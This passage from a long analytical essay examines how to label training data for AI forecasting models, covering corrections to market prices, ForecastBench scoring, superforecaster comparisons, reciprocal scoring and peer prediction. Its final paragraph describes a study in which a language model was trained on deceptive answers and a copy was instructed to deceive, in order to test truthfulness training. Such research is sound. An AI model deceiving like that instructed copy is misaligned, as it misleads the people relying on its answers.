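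Correcting for a known cause is more promising than extending a fitted curve. Gebele and Matthes divide each price by a discount for the wait, D, and cap the result at 100%:

corrected price = min(1, price / D)

If money earns 4% elsewhere, D is 0.676 for a ten-year contract, and a developer can calculate it for any horizon.

But the formula works only for the side that someone would buy and hold. In the market on the return of Jesus Christ, dividing the "no" price of $0.96 by a discount of 0.96 correctly gives 100%. Dividing the "yes" price of $0.04 by the same number gives 4.2%, which is further from the truth than 4%. In the earlier ten-year example, where every trader believes 12%, the price can be anywhere from 8% to 41%. Dividing 8% by 0.676 gives the correct 12%, but dividing 41% gives 61%. A reader can't tell from the price alone which end of the range the market is at.

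### Using the price as an input

In all these methods the price is part of the label. A developer can instead give the model the price along with the news and train on outcomes. The model can then learn when to trust the market and when to disagree with it, and the reward does not penalize justified disagreement.

The simplest version has one learned number, which sets the weight on each forecast. Alur and colleagues tried it on 322 actively traded markets, excluding sports and weather, and asked about each market at five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions. Several copies of their system search the news separately, and a supervising model looks up the points they disagree on. The system made these forecasts without seeing the price.

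The system's Brier score was worse than the market's, 0.126 against 0.111. Alur and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the two forecasts to the outcomes. The best fit gave the market 67% of the weight and the system 33%, and scored 0.106, better than either alone. The 95% confidence interval for the system's weight ran from 12% to 47%, so its forecasts almost certainly contained information that the price didn't.

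The gain depends on how far apart the two forecasts are. For a weight w on the system's forecast f and 1 − w on the price q,

score of the average = w × (score of f) + (1 − w) × (score of q) − w(1 − w) × average of (f − q)²

The weighted average of the two scores is 0.116. For the combined forecast to score 0.106, the system and the market must typically have differed by about 21 points. That fits the team's separate test on 1,750 forecasts for markets that were still open, where the typical difference was 23 points. If a developer had trained the system to match prices perfectly, the difference would be zero, and combining the two would not improve the score.

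Halawi and colleagues found the same pattern with an older system. On their test questions, the crowd scored 0.149 and the system scored 0.179. An average of the two that gave the crowd four times as much weight as the system scored 0.146.

Simply putting the price in the prompt is less reliable. On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better), while a language model that could see the price but not search the news scored 0.103. When the model could search, it scored 0.075 with the price and 0.085 without it.

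The difference seems to be whether the model has information that traders lack. Jia and colleagues trained a model on outcomes to adjust basketball market prices using recent price moves, trading volume and the activity of particular wallets. It didn't make the probabilities more accurate, and a betting strategy based on it lost money in 2026. In another test, on a mixture of markets, nine kinds of model trained on trading histories all had worse Brier scores than the latest price. The best model scored 0.173 and the price 0.162, though with only 18 test markets that gap could easily be chance. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, similarly argues from theory that market prices are already close to calibrated, so a forecaster would gain little from recalibrating them and needs new information to beat them.

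The best weight probably varies from question to question. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tested ten language models at five points in the life of 150 markets, proposes rules for when to rely on the model and when on the market. Such rules need testing on new questions, because patterns found in one set are often weaker in the next. On Halawi and colleagues' validation questions, their system did much better than the crowd when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, scoring 0.199 against 0.246. Under the same rule, it had almost no advantage on the test questions, scoring 0.238 against 0.240.

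Lee and colleagues also suggest giving the model the number of traders in a market, so that it can learn to put less weight on prices from markets with few traders. A model that relies on a price will still do badly on questions that have no market. One way to prepare it is to hide the price on some training questions, so that it also learns to forecast from the news alone.

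## Have AI forecasters already passed the crowds that would label them?

Training a model to match a crowd's forecasts can make it less accurate. For example, if the crowd is 10 points too high on some type of question and the model is only 4 points too high, matching the crowd more than doubles the model's error.

Tuning GPT-4.1's prompt to match crowd forecasts may have made the model a worse forecaster. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting site Metaculus of its own experiments, describes a search for a prompt that would bring the model's forecasts as close as possible to the Metaculus crowd's. The new prompt matched the crowd more closely than the old one, but in a live tournament of about 350 questions in autumn 2025 it earned 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the old prompt. Metaculus lists several possible causes, such as out-of-date crowd forecasts,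 and the experiment changed only the prompt, not the model's weights. Metaculus also thinks the crowd's forecast is starting to offer the best AI forecasters little signal.

### How ForecastBench keeps score

Most of the argument about whether AI has caught up concerns ForecastBench. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) introduced it, and the Forecasting Research Institute now runs it. Each round has 500 questions about the future, so models can't have memorised the answers. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from public data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a forecasting site run by RAND.

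Ten days before forecasts are due, the organisers record the price of each market question, or the crowd's forecast if the question is from Metaculus, which has no trading. They include this number with the question, so entrants can see what the crowd thinks before they answer.

Entrants answer different questions in different months, and somebody who happened to get easy ones would look brilliant on raw Brier scores. The Institute therefore subtracts a measure of difficulty. For a market question, this is the squared error of the price on the day forecasts were due:

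adjusted score = (f − o)² − (m − o)²

Here f is the forecast, o is the outcome and m is the due-date price. If the market price is 30%, the forecast is 20% and the event doesn't happen, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

The Institute then converts the average adjusted score into an index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average adjusted score + C))

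C is the market's average squared error over all resolved market questions. It was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores about 50.

This account of the scoring comes from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post based on the benchmark's public code. On the 57 resolved market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The formula converts this to 75.6, the figure published on the leaderboard.

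Under the same formula, an entrant who copied the due-date price every time would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.3, but no entrant was given that price. The older price that came with the questions was slightly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 against 0.0767, and copying it would give an index of 70.9.

| Forecast | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| 50% on everything | 50 |
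| Institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Institute's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price that came with the question | 70.9 |
| Copying the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI, the top system | 76.6 |

The baseline models get no news, so without the market price they do little better than guessing. With the price, they do worse than if they had copied it. Some models come close to copying it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the Institute's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus found that one anonymous system in the top 30 was within half a point of the market on 67% of its forecasts. That system may have copied the market or reached the same answers by itself. Superforecasters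 had the price too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

A high score on market questions doesn't show how well a model would forecast questions that have no market, and those are the questions where a developer most needs to know whether human labels would help.

The index also moves when nobody changes a forecast. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the newly resolved questions were harder for the market, which raised C by 37%. In April, the best AI system scored 75.8, while copying the due-date price would have scored 76.3.

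### The parity claim

AI systems passed the general public first. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the median public forecast had dropped from second to 22nd place on ForecastBench in a year. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Based on the trend, the Institute expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026.

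*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2026, bases that conclusion on tests that found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the best systems and the superforecasters. For the system from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

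A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there isn't enough data to separate them. Dominus's confidence intervals imply that the gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters on market questions has a standard error of about 0.012 Brier points. At the usual 5% level, only a gap of more than about 0.02 would be significant, but the superforecasters' lead over the market is 0.017. A system only as good as the due-date price could therefore be statistically indistinguishable from them on these questions. The Institute's p-values are for the overall score, which also includes dataset questions, and far more of those have resolved.

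The case for AI is stronger on dataset questions. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only these questions and adds new systems within about ten days. Early rankings can be unstable, though. Of the four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, three had fallen below them by mid-April.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an obvious interest in the answer, replied in *Not So Fast*. Several of its objections are sound. The human forecasts in the comparison come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update. Good Judgment normally has them work in teams and revise their forecasts. It also argues that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really questions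 about data. The Institute had already conceded the first point. It lists the age of the superforecasters' answers as its first caveat and warns that the statistical link between the two sets of questions gets less reliable over time.

For a developer buying labels, matching the 2024 median therefore isn't the same as matching the best forecasts that superforecasters can produce. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with a crowd's median is unfair to the model. That would matter in a contest between individuals, but a developer would use the median as the label.

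The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. The new round may measure something different from earlier rounds, because superforecasters now have better AI tools. In one experiment with 991 people, described in Metaculus's review, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

### Does anyone beat the price?

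Dominus tested whether any of 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, had beaten the market. For each entry, Dominus resampled the questions 2,000 times to see whether the average adjusted score was reliably above or below zero. Of these entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

The correction is necessary because some of the 527 tests will give impressive results by luck. Dominus estimates that about 90 entries might be exactly as good as the market, and that about two of these would appear to beat it by chance. The two entries that did appear to beat it were Cassi's system (adjusted score −0.0220, p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (−0.0173, p = 0.017).

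Dominus argues that these two p-values don't need the correction because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, which the Institute singled out because it topped a leaderboard based on largely the same questions. Testing the best of several hundred entries on the data that made it look best overstates the evidence.

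The post also misstates its main result, saying that 442 entries did worse than "the price they were shown". The test uses the adjusted score, which compares entries with the due-date price, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price they saw. On the published leaderboard, 69 of the 273 entries scored above 70.9, the score for copying that price, though Dominus didn't test which of those leads were significant. If the usual difference between the two prices applies to their questions, Cassi's lead over the price shown is about 0.030 instead of 0.022, and the superforecasters' is about 0.025 instead of 0.017.

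The post's account of the Institute's position matches the Institute's announcement, including the p-values, the 50-day wait before a system joins the main leaderboard, the caveats and the planned autumn round. One anonymous person calculated the 442 and the zero, but the data and code behind them are public.

This suggests that, for most systems on ForecastBench, the market price was still more accurate than their forecasts, even when they had a slightly older price to start from. It doesn't show that market prices are better labels for every model.

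### Tournaments on Metaculus

Metaculus's benchmark, FutureEval, compares AI systems with people on new questions, so it doesn't need an old human baseline. When it launched the benchmark in February, Metaculus (2026) projected that ordinary AI models would pass its community's forecast by April 2026 and its Pro Forecasters, a selected group of top performers, by mid-2027.

The closest contest is between a team of Pros and a team of the best bots, which are AI models inside programs that organise the research and combine several forecasts. Metaculus scores the bots on a logarithmic scale by comparing the probability they gave to the actual outcome with the probability the Pros gave it. On a yes/no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the right answer about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 57% instead of 70%.

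In four seasons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 against the Pros. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −1.25 for spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, with a p-value of 0.935. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. The best ten bots weren't typical, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

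Even with a tie in average accuracy, the Pros' forecasts could still be useful as labels. By the variance formula from the section on herding, averaging the two teams' forecasts would cut the error variance by 25% if the correlation between their errors were 0.5, but by only 5% if it were 0.9. Developers would need to know that correlation before paying for the labels, and a head-to-head score doesn't measure it.

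The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament open to people and bots. In the spring of 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot developed by Jeffrey Liang won it on 5 September, beating four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Liang told Hindustan Times that he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot.

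A cup has about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Only two of the ten best human entrants in the spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and Preseen's third-placed bot had fallen to around 40th. The scoring rewards forecasters who are close to the right answer for longest, which should favour a program that can check the news all day. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best. Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. A year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he has since changed his mind.

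### Interest rates and trading profits

The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's account of the article, the AI matched the market but didn't beat it. Before the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Training such a system on market prices would teach it very little, since it already looks them up before answering.

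Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. One correct forecast of 100% is weak evidence. If the true probability was 92%, someone who said 100% would have scored better than the market 92% of the time and terribly the rest of the time. The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions.

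People who sell forecasting systems also point to their trading profits. The section on herding described Preseen's gains on Kalshi, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, met a founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio that didn't depend on the market's direction. These founders benefit if people believe them, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it.

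A trader making fair bets with no skill would have at most a one in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for any particular trader's success, but Kalshi and Polymarket have millions of users, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, so a few extreme winners are to be expected.

Even a real trading edge doesn't show that a model is more accurate than the market on average, because traders choose their bets. A system that is less accurate than the market overall, like Bridgewater's in the last section, could make money by betting only on questions where its forecasts are better than the market's.

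The founder who profited on Kalshi told Alexander that he couldn't repeat his return, because his AI had already taken the easy money and others were now competing for it. If he is right, his trades corrected some of the prices, which are now better labels.

### How much room is there above the crowd?

If the best AI forecasters have only just matched the best people, human labels might still be useful for years, depending on how much better forecasts can get. Part of a crowd's Brier score is unavoidable noise, and only the rest can be improved. If a crowd scores 0.08, we can't tell from the score alone whether the noise is 0.079 or 0.04. A forecast that beats the crowd gives a minimum for the room left to improve, but nobody knows how to calculate a maximum. For example, averaging Bridgewater's system with market prices improved on the prices' score by about 0.005, so the prices left at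 least that much room.

Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues gave a reason in 2010 to think that the room for improvement is small. They compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on American football games and film box-office takings. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the models' on football and 6% smaller on films. The football model used only the home team's advantage and each team's win-loss record. To check that the gap wasn't small just because most football games are close to coin tosses, they repeated the comparison on games between a winning team and a losing one. The market's error was 13.0 points and the simple model's was 13.5, a difference of under 4%.

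Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that such percentages look small mainly because sport is hard to predict, since leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. The market's improvement over the football model was half as large as the improvement from knowing which teams were playing, which does not seem trivial. Political questions also leave more room for skill. By his figures, good forecasters beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04 Brier points in sport and by 0.13 on Metaculus, so the best Metaculus forecasters had already gone well past the limit that the sports data might suggest.

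He then estimated where AI might level off by assuming that its lead over the best people would be as large as one of three gaps: from simple models to prediction markets, from professional superforecasters to Samotsvety (a small team with an exceptional record), or from the best human chess players to the best programs. With the market at 50%, these hypothetical AIs would give an event that was going to happen an average probability of 54%, 56% and 62%, respectively.

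A four-point gain sounds tiny, but suppose the AI is well calibrated and always moves the same distance d away from the market's 50%. When it says 50% + d, it is right with that probability, so the average probability it gives to what actually happens is

(0.5 + d)² + (0.5 − d)² = 0.5 + 2d²

An average of 54% means d² = 0.02 and d is about 14 points, so the AI would forecast 64% or 36% when the market price is 50%. At an average of 62%, it would forecast about 74% or 26%. Its Brier score would be better than the market's by d², which is 0.02 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. If Alexander's lowest estimate is right, training such an AI to match market prices would reduce its accuracy by about as much as the gap between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters in the Good Judgment Project's last season.

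These estimates are very loose, and Alexander admits they rest partly on rough arithmetic and help from AI. He asked an AI model to repeat the 2010 comparison using recent sports prices from Polymarket and Kalshi. The result was almost the same small gap, which counts against his view, but he couldn't follow the model's reasoning and doesn't vouch for it. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will far surpass the best human forecasters.

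The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events such as elections. They think these people's forecasts are already almost as accurate as chance allows. If they're right, a good team's forecasts will stay roughly as accurate as any model's. A developer could keep using them as labels without much harm, but a strong model would learn little from them.

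Nobody has measured how much forecasters could improve on the crowd on questions about AI progress, where the crowd's record is worst. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, both AI forecasters and superforecasters have underestimated AI progress. A model that matches the crowd on these questions may therefore share its errors.

### Beyond a year

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within months. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, but that study involved only people. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but the ones that have resolved are mostly the shortest. It started in 2024, so its first ten-year questions won't resolve until 2034.

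The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but none of them were AI forecasters. Testing current models on those questions now would be unreliable, because the models may have learned the answers in training and telling them to ignore what they know doesn't work. Metaculus's review cites an experiment that measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models only pretended not to know.

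Yann Riviere, the forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, though capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously. There is slightly more evidence about conditional questions. The Institute found in about 2025 that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary ones, and its researchers told Alexander in 2026 that they still expected top superforecasters to be better at them. Human labels may therefore be more useful for training on conditional questions than on the ones that dominate the leaderboards.

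Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It gave 7% after five minutes of research. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the wording. Using her forecast as a training label would change either system very little, because both forecasts are already within her range. The three forecasts may agree because they are all accurate, or because they rely on the same evidence and share its errors.

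## What can label a question that will never resolve?

People can check the three forecasts about colds in 2040, but nobody will ever be able to check a forecast of how many lives a policy would have saved if the government had adopted it. Questions about catastrophes have a related problem, because the catastrophe can stop forecasters from collecting their rewards. Lehmann gives the example of an employee who forecasts whether her firm will go bankrupt but is rewarded only if it survives. She does best by reporting a risk of 0%, whatever she believes. Likewise, human extinction by 2100 would be an outcome, but nobody could collect a reward for having forecast it.

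People have little reason to work at an answer if a developer just asks for their opinion on such questions. The developer can instead pay them according to how their answers compare with other people's. Proper proxy scoring, from the second section, does this until outcomes arrive, while other methods have to work without any outcome.

### Asking about an untried policy

Conditional forecasts can be misleading labels for policy questions even when they are correct. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate during the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when the pandemic is bad, so deaths may be higher in scenarios with a mandate even if the mandate reduces them.

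Suppose that a severe wave and a mild wave are equally likely. Without a mandate, the severe wave kills 400,000 people and the mild one kills 100,000. A mandate prevents a tenth of the deaths in both cases, and the government imposes one in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. The correct forecasts are then

deaths if there is a mandate: 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 90,000 = 306,000

deaths if there isn't: 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 160,000

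Subtracting one from the other suggests that the mandate causes 146,000 deaths, when it actually prevents 25,000 on average. Training on outcomes wouldn't fix this, because the outcomes would show the same pattern.

Karger and colleagues ask how many people would die if the government adopted a policy immediately and nothing else changed. They also ask for a forecast without that sudden change, and estimate the policy's effect as the difference between the two forecasts. Policymakers want to know this effect, but it can't be observed from any single outcome.

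### Paying two groups to predict each other

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to research the question and report its best guess, the best way to predict that group is to do the same.

But other strategies can also be stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same answer when asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A lazy forecaster would say 0, a quick web search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. If all three say 0, none of them gains by switching to 500 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect that doing it themselves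 would lead them to her answer, they have to do it too to win.

The method therefore depends on picking forecasters whom the others trust to be diligent. It also assumes that diligent people reach the same answer, which is least likely on the hard questions where the method is most needed.

Private information is also a problem, because someone who has read an untranslated article that nobody else will find earns more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues' remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the chances may not be independent, since a team of any size will miss a Japanese article if none of its members reads Japanese. The person who finds the article must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

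A prize for matching other forecasters can also lead people who share a starting point to disregard their own research. Suppose everyone knows a report that puts pandemic deaths at 100 million, and Anna's own research suggests 500 million. She trusts the two equally, so her honest estimate is 300 million. She expects others' research to average 300 million too, but they will also average their findings with the report, so she expects them to say 200 million. If she cares only about the prize, she says 200 million. If the others reason the same way, her best answer falls to 150 million, then 125 million, and the only stable answer is the 100 million in the report.

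Karger and colleagues' formal model avoids this result because it has no shared starting point. It also assumes that forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. If Anna and the others care about both equally, she settles on about 233 million. So the prize can make people work harder, but it can also pull their answers towards common knowledge. A larger prize strengthens both effects.

### What the two studies found

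Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions that do resolve. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and new Covid cases in India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with $100 prizes. The first group competed on accuracy against outcomes, and the second on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third group knew that its winners would be drawn at random.

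The scores below are for the median person in each group, and lower is better. Karger and colleagues scaled the scores so that the third group's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.

| What the prizes depended on | People | Error of best guess | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The superforecasters' forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
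| (The superforecasters themselves) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who predicted the superforecasters' forecasts made best guesses about as accurate as those of people who predicted outcomes (p = 0.40), and both groups were clearly more accurate than the third. The first two groups also spent similar amounts of time on the survey, 44 and 41 minutes respectively.

The evidence for equal accuracy is weaker than it looks, though. Measured by group averages instead of medians, outcome scoring improved accuracy by 0.18 and reciprocal scoring by 0.12. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.07 to 0.19, so reciprocal scoring could be slightly better than outcome scoring or no better than random prizes, although the direct comparison with random prizes makes the latter unlikely.

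The measure in the last column, which seems to favour outcome scoring (p = 0.03), is flawed because it penalises wide ranges. Participants gave five percentiles for each quantity, from the 5th to the 95th, and the measure adds up their squared distances from the result. If the temperature turns out to be 75 degrees, a forecaster who honestly gave 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 gets an error of 1,125, while one who wrote 80 five times gets 125. The reciprocal group's typical range was wider than the outcome group's on eight of the ten questions and no narrower on the other two.

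A more serious limitation, which Lehmann points out, is that the study didn't have two groups predicting each other. The participants were predicting a panel of superforecasters who were competing on accuracy against outcomes, and so had a strong incentive to be accurate. The panel would not have that incentive on a question that never resolves.

In the second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 estimating how many Americans would die of Covid under 13 policies, two of which were bundles of several measures. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Their combined forecast was that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together prevent over 40,000 deaths that year. A $20 billion vaccine prize ranked last, with about 15,000 deaths prevented.

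Karger and colleagues compared these estimates with later research. The forecasters and the later studies agreed that banning large gatherings did little. The forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single measure, but several later studies found weak evidence for such orders. Because the definitions differed, neither the agreement nor the disagreement is strong evidence about the forecasters' accuracy.

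In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Alexander compared the forecasters' rank order with the paper he thought best on the subject and found it "basically okay". He added that a match wouldn't impress him much, because the forecasters could have found the same paper and repeated it. That would also explain why the two teams agreed.

The second study's forecasts of yearly Covid deaths did resolve, and they were too low. The combined median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. The forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and deaths had exceeded it by 200,000 before the end of September. The forecasts of a policy's effect might still be good, since an error common to both forecasts in a pair cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. But the error for 2020 was more than twice the largest effect the teams estimated.

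In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 respondents admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They put the typical difference at about 15%.

### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Reciprocal scoring keeps the groups apart, so neither can learn from the other. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which each forecaster sees all the earlier forecasts. People arrive one at a time and change the market's probability to whatever they think is right. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on the final forecast r, their own forecast q and the one before it, q₀:

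payment = r × log(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

If someone lowers the fusion probability from 20% to 12% and the market closes at 10%, they receive 0.1 × log(0.12/0.20) + 0.9 × log(0.88/0.80), or 0.035. If it closes at 30%, they lose 0.087. The organiser can multiply these amounts by any sum of money.

A forecaster scored against the final forecast does best by reporting what they expect that forecast to be. If all later forecasters are honest and learn from earlier forecasts, this expectation equals the forecaster's own belief about the question, for the same reason that price changes in an efficient market are unpredictable.

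However, people can also profit by misleading later forecasters. The person who moved the probability to 12% would earn 0.077 if the market closed at 3%, so they have a reason to exaggerate and hope that others follow. The flat fee addresses this by ensuring that at least k people forecast after anyone whose payment depends on the final forecast and before that forecast is made. If those k people have enough evidence of their own, one false report hardly affects the final forecast.

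The number of people required can be large. Suppose each person has a clue that is right 70% of the time. Srinivasan and colleagues' bound then requires k to be 45 to guarantee that a false report shifts the expected final forecast by at most one percentage point. If the organiser also wants 50 people whose pay depends on the final forecast, the market needs 95 people on average for a single question. The bound is conservative, so fewer people may be enough in practice.

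The proof that honesty pays requires all of the following:

- Everyone is rational, doesn't mind risk, and knows this about everyone else.
- Everyone starts from the same probabilities.
- Different evidence always leads a person to a different forecast, so others can work out what that person saw.
- People's evidence is independent once the true answer is given.
- Nobody's evidence is nearly worthless or nearly conclusive.

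All but the last are standard in the theory of ordinary prediction markets. But in an ordinary market, someone who spots a shared error can wait to be paid on the outcome. Suppose one person knows the right answer is 3% and everybody else believes 12%. If payment depends on the outcome, that person can expect to earn 0.053 by moving the market from 12% to 3%. If payment depends on the closing price instead, and the others dismiss the correction so that the market closes at 12%, the same move loses 0.081.

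Srinivasan and colleagues prove their results mathematically and haven't tested the market on people. They call such tests the most important next step.

Alexander discusses a related idea, a chain of markets. A market that opens in 2026 pays out on the price of a second market in 2031, which pays out on the price of a third in 2036, which pays out on the outcome. He notes that this looks equivalent to one long market, since traders can sell early, and chaining doesn't remove the cost of waiting, because the waits add up. Its advantage is that traders could bet on which range the next price will fall in. Someone who thinks a 50% price should be 52% would make only 4% over five years by buying shares, but might double their money by betting on the right range. The chain suits questions that resolve late better than questions that never resolve, because those give the last market no outcome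 to pay out on.

### Paying for answers that help predict other answers

The simplest way to score people against each other is to reward them for agreeing, but this favours the obvious answer. In Lehmann's example, two players label a picture of an Iberian lynx, and a player who recognises the species still scores better by writing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx".

Peer prediction pays people when their answer carries information about someone else's. In one version, which Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu developed, an outside predictor gives a probability to B's answer before and after seeing A's answer, and A's payment is

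payment = log P(B's answer, given A's) − log P(B's answer)

Suppose A and B read different studies of whether school closures saved lives. Each study is right 70% of the time, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If A's study finds that they did, B's does too with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. A scores log(0.58/0.50) = 0.148 when their answers match and log(0.42/0.50) = −0.174 when they differ. A therefore scores 0.013 on average by reporting honestly and −0.039 by reporting the opposite of the study's finding.

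But if A and B both say yes without reading anything, they match every time and earn 0.148 each, over eleven times what honest answers earn. A predictor who knows they are doing this would remove the reward by giving B's "yes" a probability of 100% both before and after seeing A's, so the payment would be log(1) − log(1) = 0. Srinivasan and colleagues' market has the same safeguard, because someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing. If everyone swaps the meanings of yes and no, they earn as much as they would by being honest. Neither method can stop this, though people are unlikely to do it by accident.

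Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. They quickly coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more, while workers paid a flat fee were more honest. The game was easy to exploit and honesty took no effort, so the comparison favoured the flat fee.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, scores people's answers without needing to know their starting beliefs. It asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Predictions score higher the closer they are to the actual shares, and answers score higher if they are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of people say yes when the group predicted 20%, each person who said yes scores log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 for that answer. The reasoning is that people who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do, so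 a person's honest answer is the most likely to exceed the group's prediction.

The serum is hard to explain, and most experimenters haven't tried. They told people only that honesty would maximise their reward, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. This works rather well. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings to charity without this statement and 47% with it, while people who really had to donate gave 44%. But honesty maximises the reward only if everyone else is honest too, and professional forecasters could work that out.

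### Peer prediction with language models

Language models don't need an explanation of the payment rule. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used the formula above to train and evaluate them, with a small model as the predictor. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they had four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions on subjects from mathematics to law. They ranked the answers by peer-prediction score and trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring ones.

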